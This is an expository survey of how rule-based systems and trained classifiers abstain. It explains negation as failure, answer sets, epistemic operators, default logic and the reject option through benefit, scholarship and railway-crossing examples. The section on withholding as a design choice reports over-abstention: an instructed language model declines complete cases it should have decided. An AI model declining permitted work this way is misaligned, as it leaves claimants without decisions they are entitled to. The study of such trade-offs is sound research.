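# Abstention and withheld conclusions: how rule-based systems and trained classifiers decline to decide

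## What it means for a system to withhold a conclusion

Abstention is an output with which an automated system gives no answer or decision on a case. Two branches of artificial intelligence developed it largely separately. A rule-based system derives conclusions from written premises, and it withholds one when the premises support neither a statement nor its negation, or support both. A trained classifier, which learns from past examples how to sort new cases, abstains when its confidence score (a number used to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right) is too low.

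Suppose that a dismissed worker claims unemployment benefit, and the file does not record whether there was misconduct. The rules might make a dismissed worker ineligible if the file shows misconduct and eligible if it shows there was none. Neither rule is satisfied, so the system returns "undecided" and can report which fact is missing. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a legal rule system that asks for such facts. When a case satisfies no rule, the program ranks the applicable rules by how far its check of their conditions got, then asks the user about the conditions that failed. It classifies the case as "undecided" only if the answers do not help. In the benefit example, a small change of wording would let the system decide without the missing fact. If the second benefit rule made a dismissed worker eligible unless the file shows misconduct, the result for the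 same file would be "eligible".

A classifier trained on past claims receives the file as a row of numbers, with a filler value where the misconduct entry should be. It might return a score of 0.72 for "eligible", which most software would turn into the label "eligible". If the designers have set a threshold of 0.80, the classifier returns no prediction, but the output doesn't show that the entry is missing.

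Language models trained on general text have done badly at withholding decisions on incomplete benefit claims. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial AI systems 250 questions on Colorado unemployment insurance, leaving decisive facts out of 139 of them (56%). All four systems had access to the statutes and official guidance. Without special instructions to withhold decisions, GPT 5.2 did so in 30% of the incomplete cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 8%, though newer models have since replaced both. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact.

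### Monotonic and non-monotonic reasoning

Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic: whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when the set grows. In non-monotonic reasoning a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) illustrates this with a three-line logic program, in which each conclusion stands to the left of the arrow and its conditions to the right:

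```
flies      ←  bird, not penguin
not-flies  ←  penguin
bird       ←  penguin
```

If "bird" is the only fact in the program, the program cannot derive "penguin", so it treats "not penguin" as true and derives "flies". Once someone adds the fact "penguin", the first line no longer applies and the program derives "not-flies". The word "not" in the first line means "cannot be derived", which logic programmers call negation as failure. The line works as a default rule, which applies unless something the program can derive blocks it.

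### The reject option, coverage and calibration

A standard classifier returns a label for every input, however strange. The reject option is the ability to return "no prediction" instead. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe a model that has it as a pair: a predictor *h*, which proposes an answer, and a rejector *r*, which accepts or rejects the case. The combined model *m* works as follows:

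m(x) = ∅ (no prediction) if *r* rejects x; otherwise m(x) = h(x)

The rejector often compares the predictor's confidence score with a threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections, and credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with a systematic treatment in terms of risk and coverage. *AbstainGNN* (2026) notes that some designers assign a penalty to each rejection, while others fix the share of cases that the model must answer and look for the best subset of that size.

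That share is the coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that the system does answer. Take a classifier that would get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong if it answered them all, an error rate of 10%. Suppose it declines the 200 claims with the lowest scores, and 60 of the 100 errors lie among those. It then answers 800 claims and gets 40 wrong:

coverage = 800 / 1,000 = 80%

selective risk = 40 / 800 = 5%

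The error rate has halved, but the classifier declined 140 claims that it would have got right. All of the gain comes from the ranking. If it had declined 200 claims at random, about 80 errors would have remained among the other 800, and the selective risk would still be 10%.

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims it scores at 0.9 turn out as predicted. A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which claims to decline. If the classifier in the example scored every claim at 0.9, it would be perfectly calibrated, because it gets 900 of the 1,000 right, but no claim's score would differ from any other's.

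Calibration has a further limit that matters more for the benefit case. Calibration concerns how sure a model should be, given the information it has. Afane and colleagues first ask whether there is enough information to answer at all. The score of 0.72 could be exactly right, in that 72% of past claimants with a blank misconduct entry did qualify. But the law makes eligibility depend on what this worker did, and a frequency among other workers does not establish that.

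### Reasons for withholding

The most familiar reason to withhold a conclusion is a missing fact, but only if that fact could change the conclusion. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a program for clinical risk scores in which a language model reads the patient's notes and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then computes every score still possible. On HEART, a score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 moderate risk. A patient with 2 documented points and no result for troponin, a blood test worth up to 2 points, could end up with 2 to 4 points, so the program withholds the category and requests the test. A patient with 0 documented points is at low risk whatever the troponin result, so the program reports low risk without waiting for it.

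On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, a version of the system that treated undocumented findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1% for the version that kept them as "unknown". The notes were cleaner than real ones and a simulated clinician answered the questions, so the difference between the two versions is more reliable than either figure alone. Real notes leave more cases undetermined; among 584 published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in only 52%.

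A missing fact affects a classifier only indirectly, because two cases that look identical on every recorded feature can then have different outcomes. Hendrickx and colleagues treat this overlap as one source of ambiguity. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives a clear example from ShARC, a test set of questions about official rules. Two records contain the same scenario, in which a Minnesotan who plans to study nursing asks about a benefit for Native American students. The expected response is a question about the applicant's status in one record and "No" in the other. The fact that distinguishes them is in a field the model never receives, so a model trained on such pairs can at best learn how often each response occurs.

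Logic has a clear advantage over classifiers in handling conflicting information. Classical logic fails here because it lets any statement follow from a contradiction, but specialists in non-monotonic reasoning have worked on the problem for decades. Their standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are generally pacifists, and Republicans generally are not. Skeptical reasoning accepts only what holds in every belief set that the rules allow, so the system draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A classifier has no counterpart to this and scores a file in which employer and claimant contradict each other as it would any other input. Filling a gap takes a new fact, while resolving a contradiction takes a judgment about whom to believe, so it makes sense to test the two separately. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) does this with tax cases,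 some with facts redacted and others with facts contradicted.

Some cases remain uncertain even when every field is filled in. More training data will not help if the relation between the features and the outcome is partly random, or if the model is too simple, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes divided by a curve. Hendrickx and colleagues group both problems under ambiguity rejection. A classifier's numbers are useful here, because a default rule about Quakers, for example, does not record whether one in ten is an exception or one in three. Bonissone, Cyrluk and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty and Incompleteness*, a paper from about 1990 that went online much later, observed that qualitative methods for incomplete information generally lack any measure of confidence. Their own system attached numbers to default rules, so that a rule could apply if the program failed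 to prove an exception "to a degree of at least" some set value.

Other cases are unlike anything in the training data because a sensor is broken, an input is deliberately misleading, or the population has changed since training. A rejector can compare each new case with the training set and turn away those that are too different. A threshold on the predictor's own confidence is not enough, because the model producing that confidence has learned nothing about such cases. Rule-based systems detect novelty only when a case happens to match no rule. If an old rule matches a situation that its drafters never imagined, the system applies the rule without flagging anything unusual.

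Finally, a computation can run out of time. This is mostly a problem for logic, since a conventional classifier does about the same amount of work for every input. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, point out that reasoning tasks over a knowledge base may be undecidable, meaning that no procedure settles every case, and that the decidable ones are often intractable. Programmers then impose a time limit. If a system with negation as failure stops searching for a proof of "penguin" after ten seconds and records the search as a failure, it will conclude that the bird flies. It should instead return a third value, distinct from both "false" and "the premises do not settle this".

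### Withholding as a design choice

The founders of logics for incomplete information were less concerned with caution than with reaching conclusions from what was known. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, began from the observation that people and intelligent programs "must often jump to the conclusion" that the objects they can show to have a property are the only ones that have it. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, justified default assumptions by the need to reason about "incompletely specified worlds". Delgrande and colleagues still describe the subject as reasoning and acting on incomplete information by "filling in the gaps".

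The closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the system cannot derive as false, has the same purpose. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database tells the client that there is none, which is the right answer if the database is complete. If a benefits file is incomplete, the same assumption can lead a system to conclude that a claimant committed no misconduct because none is recorded, or to deny a claim because the file doesn't mention a job search. Reiter was well aware of this danger and opened *On Reasoning by Default* with a verse that begins "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know".

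Skeptical reasoning withholds a conclusion only when arguments conflict. A skeptical reasoner declines to conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, but concludes that Tweety flies even with no evidence on whether Tweety is a penguin. To prevent the second conclusion, someone has to rewrite the rule to require proof that Tweety is not a penguin. How cautious the system should be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the logic does not contain. John Horty, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point about one contested class of conclusions, those that a system can reach only through arguments that contradict each other along the way. He considers them acceptable when conclusions are valuable and errors do little harm, but would avoid them "when the cost of error rises".

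According to Afane and colleagues, early legal expert systems deferred when a required fact was unavailable. These systems were decision trees with a separate node for every legally relevant fact, and Kevin Ashley, whom the paper quotes, judged them incapable of non-monotonic reasoning. They stopped when a fact was missing because they had no way to proceed without it. They also never scaled, since experts had to translate the statutes by hand, provision by provision.

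The ability to abstain must also be added deliberately to trained systems. In classifiers, the rejector provides it. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that language models that reason step by step before answering notice when a premise is missing but answer anyway, and attributes this to training that rewards verifiable answers to solvable problems. A two-sentence instruction that permits abstention but adds no new facts markedly changes their behavior, which the paper interprets as evidence that the models already detect whether the premises suffice. That may be so, but an instruction can also make a model more cautious across the board. When Afane and colleagues gave GPT 5.2 detailed directions to defer on missing facts, its accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. The directions reduced under-abstention (deciding cases that the system should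 have declined) partly by causing over-abstention (declining cases that it should have decided).

### Refusing a request and taking no action

Chatbots also decline to answer when a request is harmful. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues) defines abstention as any refusal to answer and includes conflict with human values among its grounds. This broad definition suits a survey of chatbot behaviour, but it covers two kinds of refusal that more information should affect differently. A system that abstains because it lacks a fact should answer once it has the fact, but a system that refuses to help with a violent act may well know the answer already, and more detail about the act should not change its refusal. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats the two separately. It has models express uncertainty to reduce the damage from mistakes,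 and refuse or give a safe partial answer when instructions are harmful.

Inside language models, refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge partly overlap. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues built 213 sets of closely matched questions, such as a request for the phone number of a fictional person and one for that of a real private person, each paired with a harmless version that the models answer. They measured how a model's internal activity shifts between the refused and the answered version. In six models, the shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. A detector trained on safety refusals also identified refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge identified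 safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing. The study included only questions on which all six models behaved as intended, so the figures describe clear cases. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the mechanisms are partly shared. A developer who trains a model to refuse more harmful requests therefore has reason to check whether it has also become more likely to say that it does not know.

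Some action also follows every abstention, and that fallback is a separate decision, whether or not the designers made it deliberately. It may be deferral, which passes the case to a person or another system. In Vera Zúñiga's analysis of patient safety, a case that no further question could settle went into the highest risk category still possible. With a simulated clinician who sometimes could not answer or answered wrongly, this put 9.6% to 12.9% of patients in too high a category, an error that Vera Zúñiga accepts as the safer one. A fallback can also go unnoticed. The models in *Solving versus Verifying* return either a dollar amount or "null", their way of abstaining, and the set-up imitates a pipeline that feeds the number straight into a tax calculation. If the next program in such a pipeline reads "null" as zero, which is a valid tax bill, the abstention becomes a ruling that the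 taxpayer owes nothing. The dismissed worker faces the reverse problem, because an agency that pays only on a finding of eligibility pays nothing on "undecided", and that is hard to tell from a denial until someone reviews the file.

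## Writing rules that can answer "unknown"

A rule system can return "undecided" on the dismissed worker only if its language can express that outcome, and early logic programming languages could not. A classical theory can prove a statement, refute it or leave it open. As Gelfond pointed out in *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information* (1994), a traditional logic program allows only two outcomes for a query, because it answers "no" to whatever it fails to prove.

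Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, had removed this limit by adding a second negation. Strong negation, written ¬p, holds only when the program derives that p is false, while negation as failure, written "not p", holds whenever the program cannot derive p. The answer to a query p is "yes" if the program derives p, "no" if it derives ¬p and "unknown" if it derives neither. If it derives both, the rules conflict. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes their smallest example, a program with the single rule ¬q ← not p. The program cannot derive p, so it derives ¬q. It therefore answers "no" to the query q and "unknown" to the query p.

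### The railway crossing

The standard illustration of the two negations is a school bus at a railway crossing. Schweimeier and Schroeder (2003), in *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, credit the example to John McCarthy and its first publication to Gelfond and Lifschitz. The bus may cross if no train is approaching, which a programmer can write in two ways:

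```
cross  ←  not train
cross  ←  ¬train
```

Under the first rule, the bus crosses if the program cannot derive that a train is coming. When something blocks the driver's view, the program has no facts about trains, so "not train" holds and the bus drives onto the tracks. Sensors do not remove the problem because, as *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) points out, a silent sensor may mean that no train is coming or that the sensor is faulty. Under the second rule, the bus crosses only if the program derives that there is no train, so it waits when the view is blocked. The Louisiana Administrative Code similarly forbids a school bus driver to move off after a train has passed until the driver is certain that no other train, perhaps hidden by the first, is approaching on another track.

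The second rule withholds permission to cross but doesn't forbid crossing. With the view blocked, the program answers "unknown" to "cross". Schweimeier and Schroeder also give a stricter rule:

```
¬cross  ←  not ¬train
```

Now the program derives a definite "do not cross" whenever it has not established that the track is clear, even if it cannot determine whether a train is coming. That is a sensible choice for a dangerous action, as long as it is deliberate.

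A third option is to find out more. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses a version by Leite in which the driver listens when there is no evidence either way:

```
cross   ←  ¬train
wait    ←  train
listen  ←  not train, not ¬train
```

In this version, once a train has passed, the programmer should delete the fact "train" so that the driver listens again. Replacing it with "¬train" would send the bus across, possibly in front of a second train.

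### From missing facts to "unknown"

To build a rule base that separates "false" from "not established", a programmer starts with the predicates, the properties and relations that the rules mention, and decides what a missing fact means for each. Under the closed-world assumption it means "false". Gelfond and Lifschitz write this assumption as an ordinary rule, so a program can adopt it for some predicates and not for others:

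```
¬p(x)  ←  not p(x)
```

With this rule in the program, "not p" and "¬p" are interchangeable in the conditions of other rules. Without it, p keeps the open-world reading, so a missing fact leaves p unknown. According to the artint.info textbook page *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, closing the world requires the agent to know everything relevant about it. A benefits agency's ledger of its own payments meets that condition because the agency made every payment. The misconduct entry doesn't, because it depends on an employer who may never have replied.

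A programmer can also close a predicate on a condition. In one program by Schweimeier and Schroeder, failing to see a train establishes that there is none only if the driver is wearing glasses. The benefits agency could treat a blank misconduct entry in the same way, and read it as "no misconduct" only if the employer has returned a completed form that asks about it:

```
¬train          ←  not train, wears_glasses
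¬misconduct(x)  ←  not misconduct(x), form_complete(x)
```

The next step is to write explicit rules for the negative conclusion. Classical logic would supply some of these for free: from "if not q, then p" and "not p", it follows that q. A logic program with the rule p ← ¬q and the fact ¬p does not derive q, because it applies rules in one direction only. Every route to a "no" therefore needs its own rule. Last comes a rule for the cases in which the program derives neither answer. For the dismissed worker, the result might look like this:

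```
eligible(x)   ←  dismissed(x), ¬misconduct(x)
¬eligible(x)  ←  dismissed(x), misconduct(x)
ask(x)        ←  dismissed(x), not eligible(x), not ¬eligible(x)
```

### The scholarship program

Gelfond's best-known example follows the same plan. A college awards scholarships according to students' grade point average (GPA) and minority status, and its committee interviews any student whose eligibility the first three rules do not determine:

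```
1.  eligible(x)   ←  highGPA(x)
2.  eligible(x)   ←  fairGPA(x), minority(x)
3.  ¬eligible(x)  ←  ¬highGPA(x), ¬fairGPA(x)
4.  interview(x)  ←  not eligible(x), not ¬eligible(x)
```

The database contains two facts about a student named Ann, fairGPA(ann) and ¬highGPA(ann), and nothing about her minority status. What the program concludes about Ann depends on its answer sets, the consistent sets of beliefs that it supports. A candidate set passes or fails the following test:

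1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not L" where L is in the candidate set.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, which the candidate satisfies.
3. Find the smallest set that satisfies the rules and facts that are left. If it is identical to the candidate, the candidate is an answer set.

The candidate {fairGPA(ann), ¬highGPA(ann), interview(ann)} contains neither eligible(ann) nor ¬eligible(ann), so both conditions of rule 4 drop out and interview(ann) becomes a fact. None of the other rules applies, because rule 1 requires a high average, rule 2 requires minority status and rule 3 requires an average that is not fair. The smallest set is therefore the candidate itself, so it passes. If the candidate had contained eligible(ann) instead of interview(ann), step 1 would have deleted rule 4, and the remaining rules would have produced only the two facts about Ann's grades. That candidate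 fails because no remaining rule produces eligible(ann).

The program has no other answer set, so Ann gets an interview. If someone later adds minority(ann), rule 2 makes her eligible and she no longer gets an interview.

### A student with two possible records

The program runs into trouble with Mike, about whom the college knows only that his average is fair or high:

```
fairGPA(mike) or highGPA(mike)
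```

Step 3 can now produce more than one smallest set, because either half of the statement is enough to satisfy it. Leave rule 4 out at first. If Mike's average is high, rule 1 makes him eligible. If it is fair, nothing follows, because his minority status is missing. The program has two answer sets:

```
{highGPA(mike), eligible(mike)}
{fairGPA(mike)}
```

When there are several answer sets, Gelfond counts an answer as "yes" only if every set contains the statement, and as "no" only if every set contains its strong negation. Mike's eligibility is therefore unknown, and under the college's policy he should have an interview. But adding rule 4 gives this:

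```
{highGPA(mike), eligible(mike)}
{fairGPA(mike), interview(mike)}
```

Only the second set contains the interview, so the answer to "should the committee interview Mike?" is also "unknown". This happens because the program tests "not eligible(mike)" inside one answer set at a time, and in the first set Mike is eligible. Seeing that his status is undetermined requires comparing the two sets, which rule 4 cannot do. Replacing the "or" statement with a pair of default rules, under which each average holds unless the other does, produces the same two sets. Software that reads only the first answer set it receives could even report that Mike is eligible.

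Gelfond's repair is an operator K, for "is known", which looks across all the answer sets. K eligible(mike) holds only if every one of them contains eligible(mike). The new interview rule is:

```
4'.  interview(x)  ←  not K eligible(x), not K ¬eligible(x)
```

Gelfond called programs with such operators epistemic specifications. Their solutions are world views, each of which is a collection of answer sets. The test is similar to the earlier one. We guess a collection, use it to settle every condition that contains K, and compute the answer sets of what remains. The guess is a world view if it contains exactly those answer sets. *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications* (Truszczyński, 2011) works through Mike's case with a slightly different third rule, which makes students with a low average ineligible.

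Suppose first that K eligible(mike) holds. Rule 4' then drops out, and {fairGPA(mike)} is one of the answer sets. It doesn't contain eligible(mike), which contradicts the supposition. K ¬eligible(mike) cannot hold either, because nothing in the program gives Mike a low average. Both conditions of rule 4' are therefore met, interview(mike) becomes a fact and the only world view consists of two sets:

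```
{highGPA(mike), eligible(mike), interview(mike)}
{fairGPA(mike), interview(mike)}
```

The program now answers "unknown" about Mike's eligibility and "yes" about his interview.

The closed-world rule needs a similar repair. Suppose that an investigation establishes that Ali or Ben, or both, took part in a theft. Under the simple rule, ¬p(x) ← not p(x), each answer set names one of them and clears the other. The program then concludes that at least one of the two is innocent, for which there is no evidence. Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021), in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications*, give a version with a second operator, M, which holds if at least one answer set contains the statement:

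```
¬p(x)  ←  not M p(x)
```

This rule clears a third person whom no answer set names, and it leaves open whether both Ali and Ben took part.

### What remains disputed

Researchers still disagree about which world views some programs should have. The disagreement began with the rule p ← K p, which makes p true if p is known. Under Gelfond's 1994 definition, this rule has two world views, one in which nothing is believed and one in which p is believed. The second qualifies only because assuming that p is known makes p true. Fandinno and colleagues call this result "clearly unintended" and show that sensible rules can produce the same loop. For example, a rule might count a person as trustworthy if someone known to be trustworthy vouches for them. Two strangers who vouch for each other could then both count as trustworthy, even if nobody else vouches for them.

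Gelfond tried for several years to correct the definition, gave up, and returned to it in 2011. Other researchers have since proposed several alternatives. Su (2025), in *Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain*, describes many competing definitions "without a common agreement" and proposes a framework for comparing them. Researchers agree on the intended reading of p ← K p. For p ← M p, some accept both world views, while others accept only one and disagree about which. Shen and Eiter (2025), in *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle*, accept only the one that contains p. Su takes no position on M and uses a different operator, for which the corresponding rule should leave p out.

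Researchers also disagree about the standards for judging a definition. Under one proposed standard, constraint monotonicity, adding a rule that only excludes possibilities should never create a new world view. Another, foundedness, rules out beliefs that rest only on one another. Shen and Eiter use examples about companies that control other companies to argue that both standards can exclude solutions the problem calls for. They would instead require that a program build its beliefs up in levels from its rules and treat as much as possible as unproven. They concede that it does not seem possible to prove in general that a definition matches what programmers intend, so the case for any definition rests largely on examples. Circular support is also a problem in languages that combine rules with formal vocabularies, and *A New Well-Supported Semantics for Description Logic Programs* (2026)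 offers another definition for these languages.

Truszczyński found that adding K also makes reasoning computationally harder in the worst case. Solvers do exist, and *Solving Epistemic Logic Programs using Generate-and-Test with Propagation* (2024) describes one approach.

The scholarship program needs little of this apparatus, because its eligibility rules do not depend on who gets an interview. A programmer can compute all the answer sets of rules 1 to 3, record which conclusions they share and then apply the interview rule to that record. This order no longer works if eligibility also depends on the interview. Suppose the college adds a rule that students are eligible if they get an interview and pass it, and the database already lists Mike as having passed. If his eligibility is unknown, he gets an interview, which makes him eligible in every answer set, so his eligibility is known.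 If it is known, he gets no interview, so it is unknown. The program therefore has no world view and returns nothing about any student. Separate predicates for eligibility before and after the interview would solve the problem.

### Business rules with missing data

Companies that have never used a logic program have the same difficulty with decision tables. In August 2016 the Decision Management Community, a forum for specialists in business rules, posted a challenge called "Greeting a Customer with Unknown Data". It asked for rules that open a message with, say, "Good evening, Mr. Bond" when the company may not know the customer's local time, gender or marital status. In *Solving "Greeting a Customer with Unknown Data" Challenge with Epistemic DMN*, Marković and Denecker report that the challenge had received one proposed solution after eight years, and they add their own.

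Some gaps in the data don't matter. If the customer's country spans several time zones and the local time is somewhere between 8 and 10, "Good morning" is right in all of them. If it is somewhere between 10 and 14, no single time-based greeting fits them all, and the system should use "Hello". Other gaps need their own form of address. The system uses "Ms." for a woman whose marital status is missing and "Customer" for a person whose gender is missing.

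Marković and Denecker criticize three common workarounds. A default value, used when no rule applies, cannot distinguish a missing marital status from a missing gender. Another method computes the decision for every possible value and uses the result if it is always the same, much as Vera Zúñiga's clinical program reports low risk when no missing result could change the category. This method handles the time zones well, but it can never produce "Customer", because the possible salutations for a person of unknown gender differ. The third workaround adds a special value such as "Unknown" or NULL to the data. This can record that the time is missing but not that it lies between 8 and 10, and programmers often use NULL to mean that no value exists.

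To show why the last confusion matters, Marković and Denecker extended the challenge to a company that sells graphics cards:

| What the company knows | Message |
|---|---|
| The customer has a card, and which one | Advertisement with a performance comparison |
| The customer has a card, but not which one | Advertisement with a form for making the comparison |
| The customer has no card | Advertisement with a discount offer |
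| Not whether the customer has a card | Poll asking which card, if any, the customer has |

A single NULL in the "card" field could stand for any of the last three rows.

Their solution is an epistemic version of DMN (Decision Model and Notation), a standard format for decision tables. A condition in ordinary DMN concerns the actual value of an input, but in the epistemic version it holds only if it is true in every situation compatible with what the company knows. This is also what K means in a logic program. Suppose people born in 1960 or earlier may retire, people born later may not, and a worker's file shows only that the birth year is 1959 or 1961. Neither row applies, and the designer can add a row for "unknown". The tables also avoid self-supporting beliefs, because the underlying logic forbids circular use of K.

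According to Marković and Denecker, neither standard DMN nor two established commercial systems, Corticon and OpenRules, can accept an input known only to lie within a set of values. Their own system is a proof of concept. They could not test it exhaustively because the inputs can take 768 combinations of values, which yields about 10^231 possible states of knowledge. Instead, they argued for its correctness rule by rule.

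### Typical faults

A closed-world predicate that draws on incomplete data is the hardest fault to notice, because it returns "false" instead of "unknown" when a fact is missing. To find it, a tester can delete one fact from a complete file and run the program again. If the program now treats the deleted fact as false, the predicate is closed-world, which is a mistake if its source is incomplete.

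A missing negative rule has the opposite symptom: the program answers "unknown" even when the file is complete. At the crossing, a program with cross ← ¬train but no way to derive ¬train would keep the bus waiting forever. Gelfond's scholarship rules contain a gap of this kind, perhaps intentionally. SWI-Prolog hosts a runnable version of the program from a textbook by Baral, in which the third rule makes students ineligible if they lack both a high average and "special" status, which plays the part of minority status. The gap is in a different place there:

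| Grade average | Minority or special status | Gelfond's rules | Textbook version |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes or no | Eligible | Eligible |
| Fair | Yes | Eligible | Eligible |
| Fair | No | Interview | Not eligible |
| Below fair | Yes | Not eligible | Interview |
| Below fair | No | Not eligible | Not eligible |

The students in the two "Interview" cells have complete files, so an interview that only collects missing facts would not help them. The committee has to decide these cases itself, or someone has to write another rule. A program with both versions of the third rule would decide every complete file.

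Finally, a later rule can turn "unknown" into "no". This usually happens through a line such as deny(x) ← not eligible(x), which rejects both the ineligible and the undetermined. An auditor can compare the number of denials with the number of cases in which the program derived ¬eligible. Any excess denials are people the system rejected without establishing that they were ineligible. Even specialists can easily make this mistake. In the decision table that Marković and Denecker printed for the graphics cards, the row for customers who may or may not have a card assigns the discount offer meant for customers known to have none. Their specification and list of results both assign the poll instead, so the error is probably only in the printed table. But a company that copied the table would treat every customer whose card ownership was unknown as having no card.

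## Deciding what rules conclude when they conflict

Rules that describe what is normally true often conflict, unlike the benefit rules in the previous section, which never do because one requires misconduct and the other requires its absence. Someone has to decide what a system concludes from conflicting rules, and much of the work on this question starts from the default logic Reiter published in 1980.

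### Default rules and extensions

A default rule in Reiter's logic has three parts, written (A : B) / C. The prerequisite A must already be among the system's beliefs. The justification B only has to be consistent with those beliefs, so despite its name it needs no evidence. If both conditions hold, the system adds the conclusion C. "Birds fly" becomes (bird : flies) / flies. The rule (dismissed : no misconduct) / eligible makes a dismissed worker eligible unless the system's beliefs imply misconduct.

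Which defaults apply depends on the final set of beliefs, which in turn depends on which defaults apply. Reiter handles this circularity by guessing a set E and testing it, much like the test for answer sets. We start from the known facts and add everything that follows from them in classical logic. We then apply each default whose prerequisite is already in the set we are building and whose justification does not contradict E, and repeat both steps until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension, a self-supporting set of beliefs.

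Richard Nixon's case looks like this:

```
facts:      Quaker, Republican
default 1:  (Quaker : pacifist) / pacifist
default 2:  (Republican : ¬pacifist) / ¬pacifist
```

Suppose we guess the two facts plus "pacifist", with their logical consequences. Default 1 applies because the guess does not contain "¬pacifist". Default 2 does not apply because the guess contradicts its justification. Adding Default 1's conclusion to the facts, with their logical consequences, gives back the set we guessed, so that set is an extension. By the same reasoning, the facts plus "¬pacifist" form a second extension.

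The facts that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican do not form an extension on their own. If they did, neither default's justification would be contradicted, so both defaults would apply and conclude that he is and is not a pacifist. Each extension therefore contains one of these two conclusions, and the system can detect that the question is open only by comparing the extensions.

According to *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010), a theory with *n* defaults can have any number of extensions from 0 to 2ⁿ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with no extensions, a default that concludes ¬p whenever p is consistent with the system's beliefs. Concluding ¬p makes p inconsistent with those beliefs, so the default no longer applies. This cannot happen if every default is normal, meaning its justification and conclusion are the same, as in both defaults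 about Nixon.

### Credulous and skeptical answers

Some conflicts between rules can be resolved by giving one rule priority. A rule about penguins overrides one about birds because it is more specific, and in law a higher-ranking or later statute can prevail over another. No such principle determines whether Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, given the rules that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not.

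Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, describes two credulous policies. The first is to pick one extension and believe everything in it. People often reason this way, but if the choice is arbitrary, two runs on the same file can give opposite answers. Bonissone and colleagues proposed selecting the most likely extension using the numbers they attached to default rules. The second policy accepts whatever appears in at least one extension. It accepts both "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist", but not the two joined by "and", because no extension contains that combined statement. Such a list can help someone choose between courses of action, but it doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist.

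A skeptical reasoner accepts only what every extension contains, so it withholds both conflicting conclusions. If a theory has no extensions, every statement passes this test trivially, so software should report an error instead of "yes".

At the end of the 1980s, neither skeptical nor credulous reasoning satisfied researchers. Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński recall in *Origins of Answer-Set Programming* (2011) that skeptical reasoning supported few interesting conclusions, while credulous reasoning came with no guidance on which set of beliefs to choose.

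### Three kinds of caution on one program

Skeptical reasoning is only one way to be cautious. This program separates it from two others:

```
p  ←  not q
q  ←  not p
r  ←  p
r  ←  q
```

The program has two answer sets, {p, r} and {q, r}. Skeptical reasoning leaves p and q unknown but accepts r, which is in both.

The well-founded semantics builds a single set of conclusions in which each statement is true, false or undefined. *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* (Brass, 2022) describes a procedure that starts with every statement undefined. In each round, a statement becomes true if some rule for it has all its conditions established, and the largest unfounded group of statements becomes false. A group is unfounded if every rule for its members either has a condition that already fails or needs some member of the group to be true. In a program whose only rule is p ← p, for example,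 p becomes false because only p itself supports it.

In the four-rule program, the first round changes nothing. The rule for p needs q to be false, but q is not unfounded, because the rule for q could still apply. Likewise, the rule for q needs p to be false, but p is not unfounded either. Since r depends on both p and q, the process stops with all three undefined.

Dung's grounded extension (1995) reaches a similar result by comparing arguments. One argument can attack another by supporting the opposite conclusion or by showing that the other's evidence doesn't support its conclusion. For instance, if an object looks red but is under a red light, the light undermines the inference that the object is red, without showing that it is some other colour. To compute the grounded extension, we first accept every argument that nothing attacks. We then accept every argument whose attackers are all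 attacked by arguments we have already accepted, and repeat this step until there are no more to add.

An attack therefore does not always defeat an argument permanently. Prakken gives an example in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*. One argument concludes that Tweety flies because it is a bird. A second concludes that Tweety does not fly because an observer reports that it is a penguin. A third concludes that the report is unreliable because the observation took place in a blizzard. Nothing attacks the third argument, so we accept it. It defeats the second, and we can again conclude that Tweety flies.

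In the four-rule program, the argument for p assumes "not q" and the argument for q assumes "not p", so each attacks the other. Each argument for r builds on one of these two and has the same attacker. Every argument is attacked, so the grounded extension is empty.

| Method | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical reasoning over answer sets | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted |
| Well-founded semantics | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
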